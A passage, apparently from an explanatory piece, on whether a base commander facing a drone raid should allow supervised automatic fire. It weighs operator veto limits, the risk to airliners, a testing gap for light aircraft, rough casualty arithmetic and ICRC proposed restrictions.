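| Working veto | Not for each drone | The operator can check only about five of the 40 |
| Emergency stop | Yes, for guns and interceptors | Rounds in the air and interceptors in their last seconds continue |
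| Safe response to lost contact | Yes | The enemy can't jam the cable, and the guns stop if it breaks |
| Records | Yes | The system stores every track, including those it did not fire at |

The air route is far enough away to be safe from some weapons but not others. An interceptor flying at 80 m/s could reach the route in about four minutes, so the commander limits each flight to 60 seconds, or 4.8 km. The missiles stay in semi-automatic mode. The jammer could disrupt navigation on airliners well beyond 20 km, so it stays off unless the commander has coordinated its use with air traffic control.

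The veto fails for individual drones. Instead of trying to check all 40, the operator can more usefully watch the west, keep a line open to air traffic control and stop all automatic fire if anything approaches from there. An airliner that left the route and flew straight at the base at 230 m/s would take about 65 seconds to reach the closed zone, and a light aircraft at 60 m/s just over four minutes. This plan depends on a radar that can detect the light aircraft.

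The gap in testing is more serious. The software made no errors on 3,000 harmless tracks, but none of them was a light aircraft, so the result is poor evidence of how it would classify one. Until the base has tested the software with a light aircraft, the commander should permit automatic fire only at tracks that come from the east with the attackers and that a thermal camera also classifies as drones.

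As a rough calculation, if one person dies for every four drones that hit, the 32 drones would kill eight people. Counting deaths alone, automatic fire would be worthwhile if it added less than about a 5% chance of shooting down an airliner with 150 people on board. But even at 4%, a base attacked on 25 nights would shoot down one airliner on average. Few governments would accept that, so the commander should demand an added risk far below 5%.

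The attack drones meet the ICRC's proposed restriction on targets, and the zone and the time limit meet two of its other restrictions. Whether the restriction on civilians is met depends on what is on the ground below. If a village lies under the eastern approach, wreckage and stray rounds could hit it, and the ICRC's proposal would rule out automatic fire in that direction.

The commander would have much less reason to use automatic mode if eight trained operators were on duty. The ICRC argues that the law may require an attacker to choose another feasible method if it allows human intervention and reduces civilian harm. If there is only one operator and no village below, supervised automatic fire by the guns and interceptors is defensible until the raid ends. The commander should then return them to semi-automatic mode, because a lone aircraft an hour later is much more likely to be flown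 by a lost civilian.
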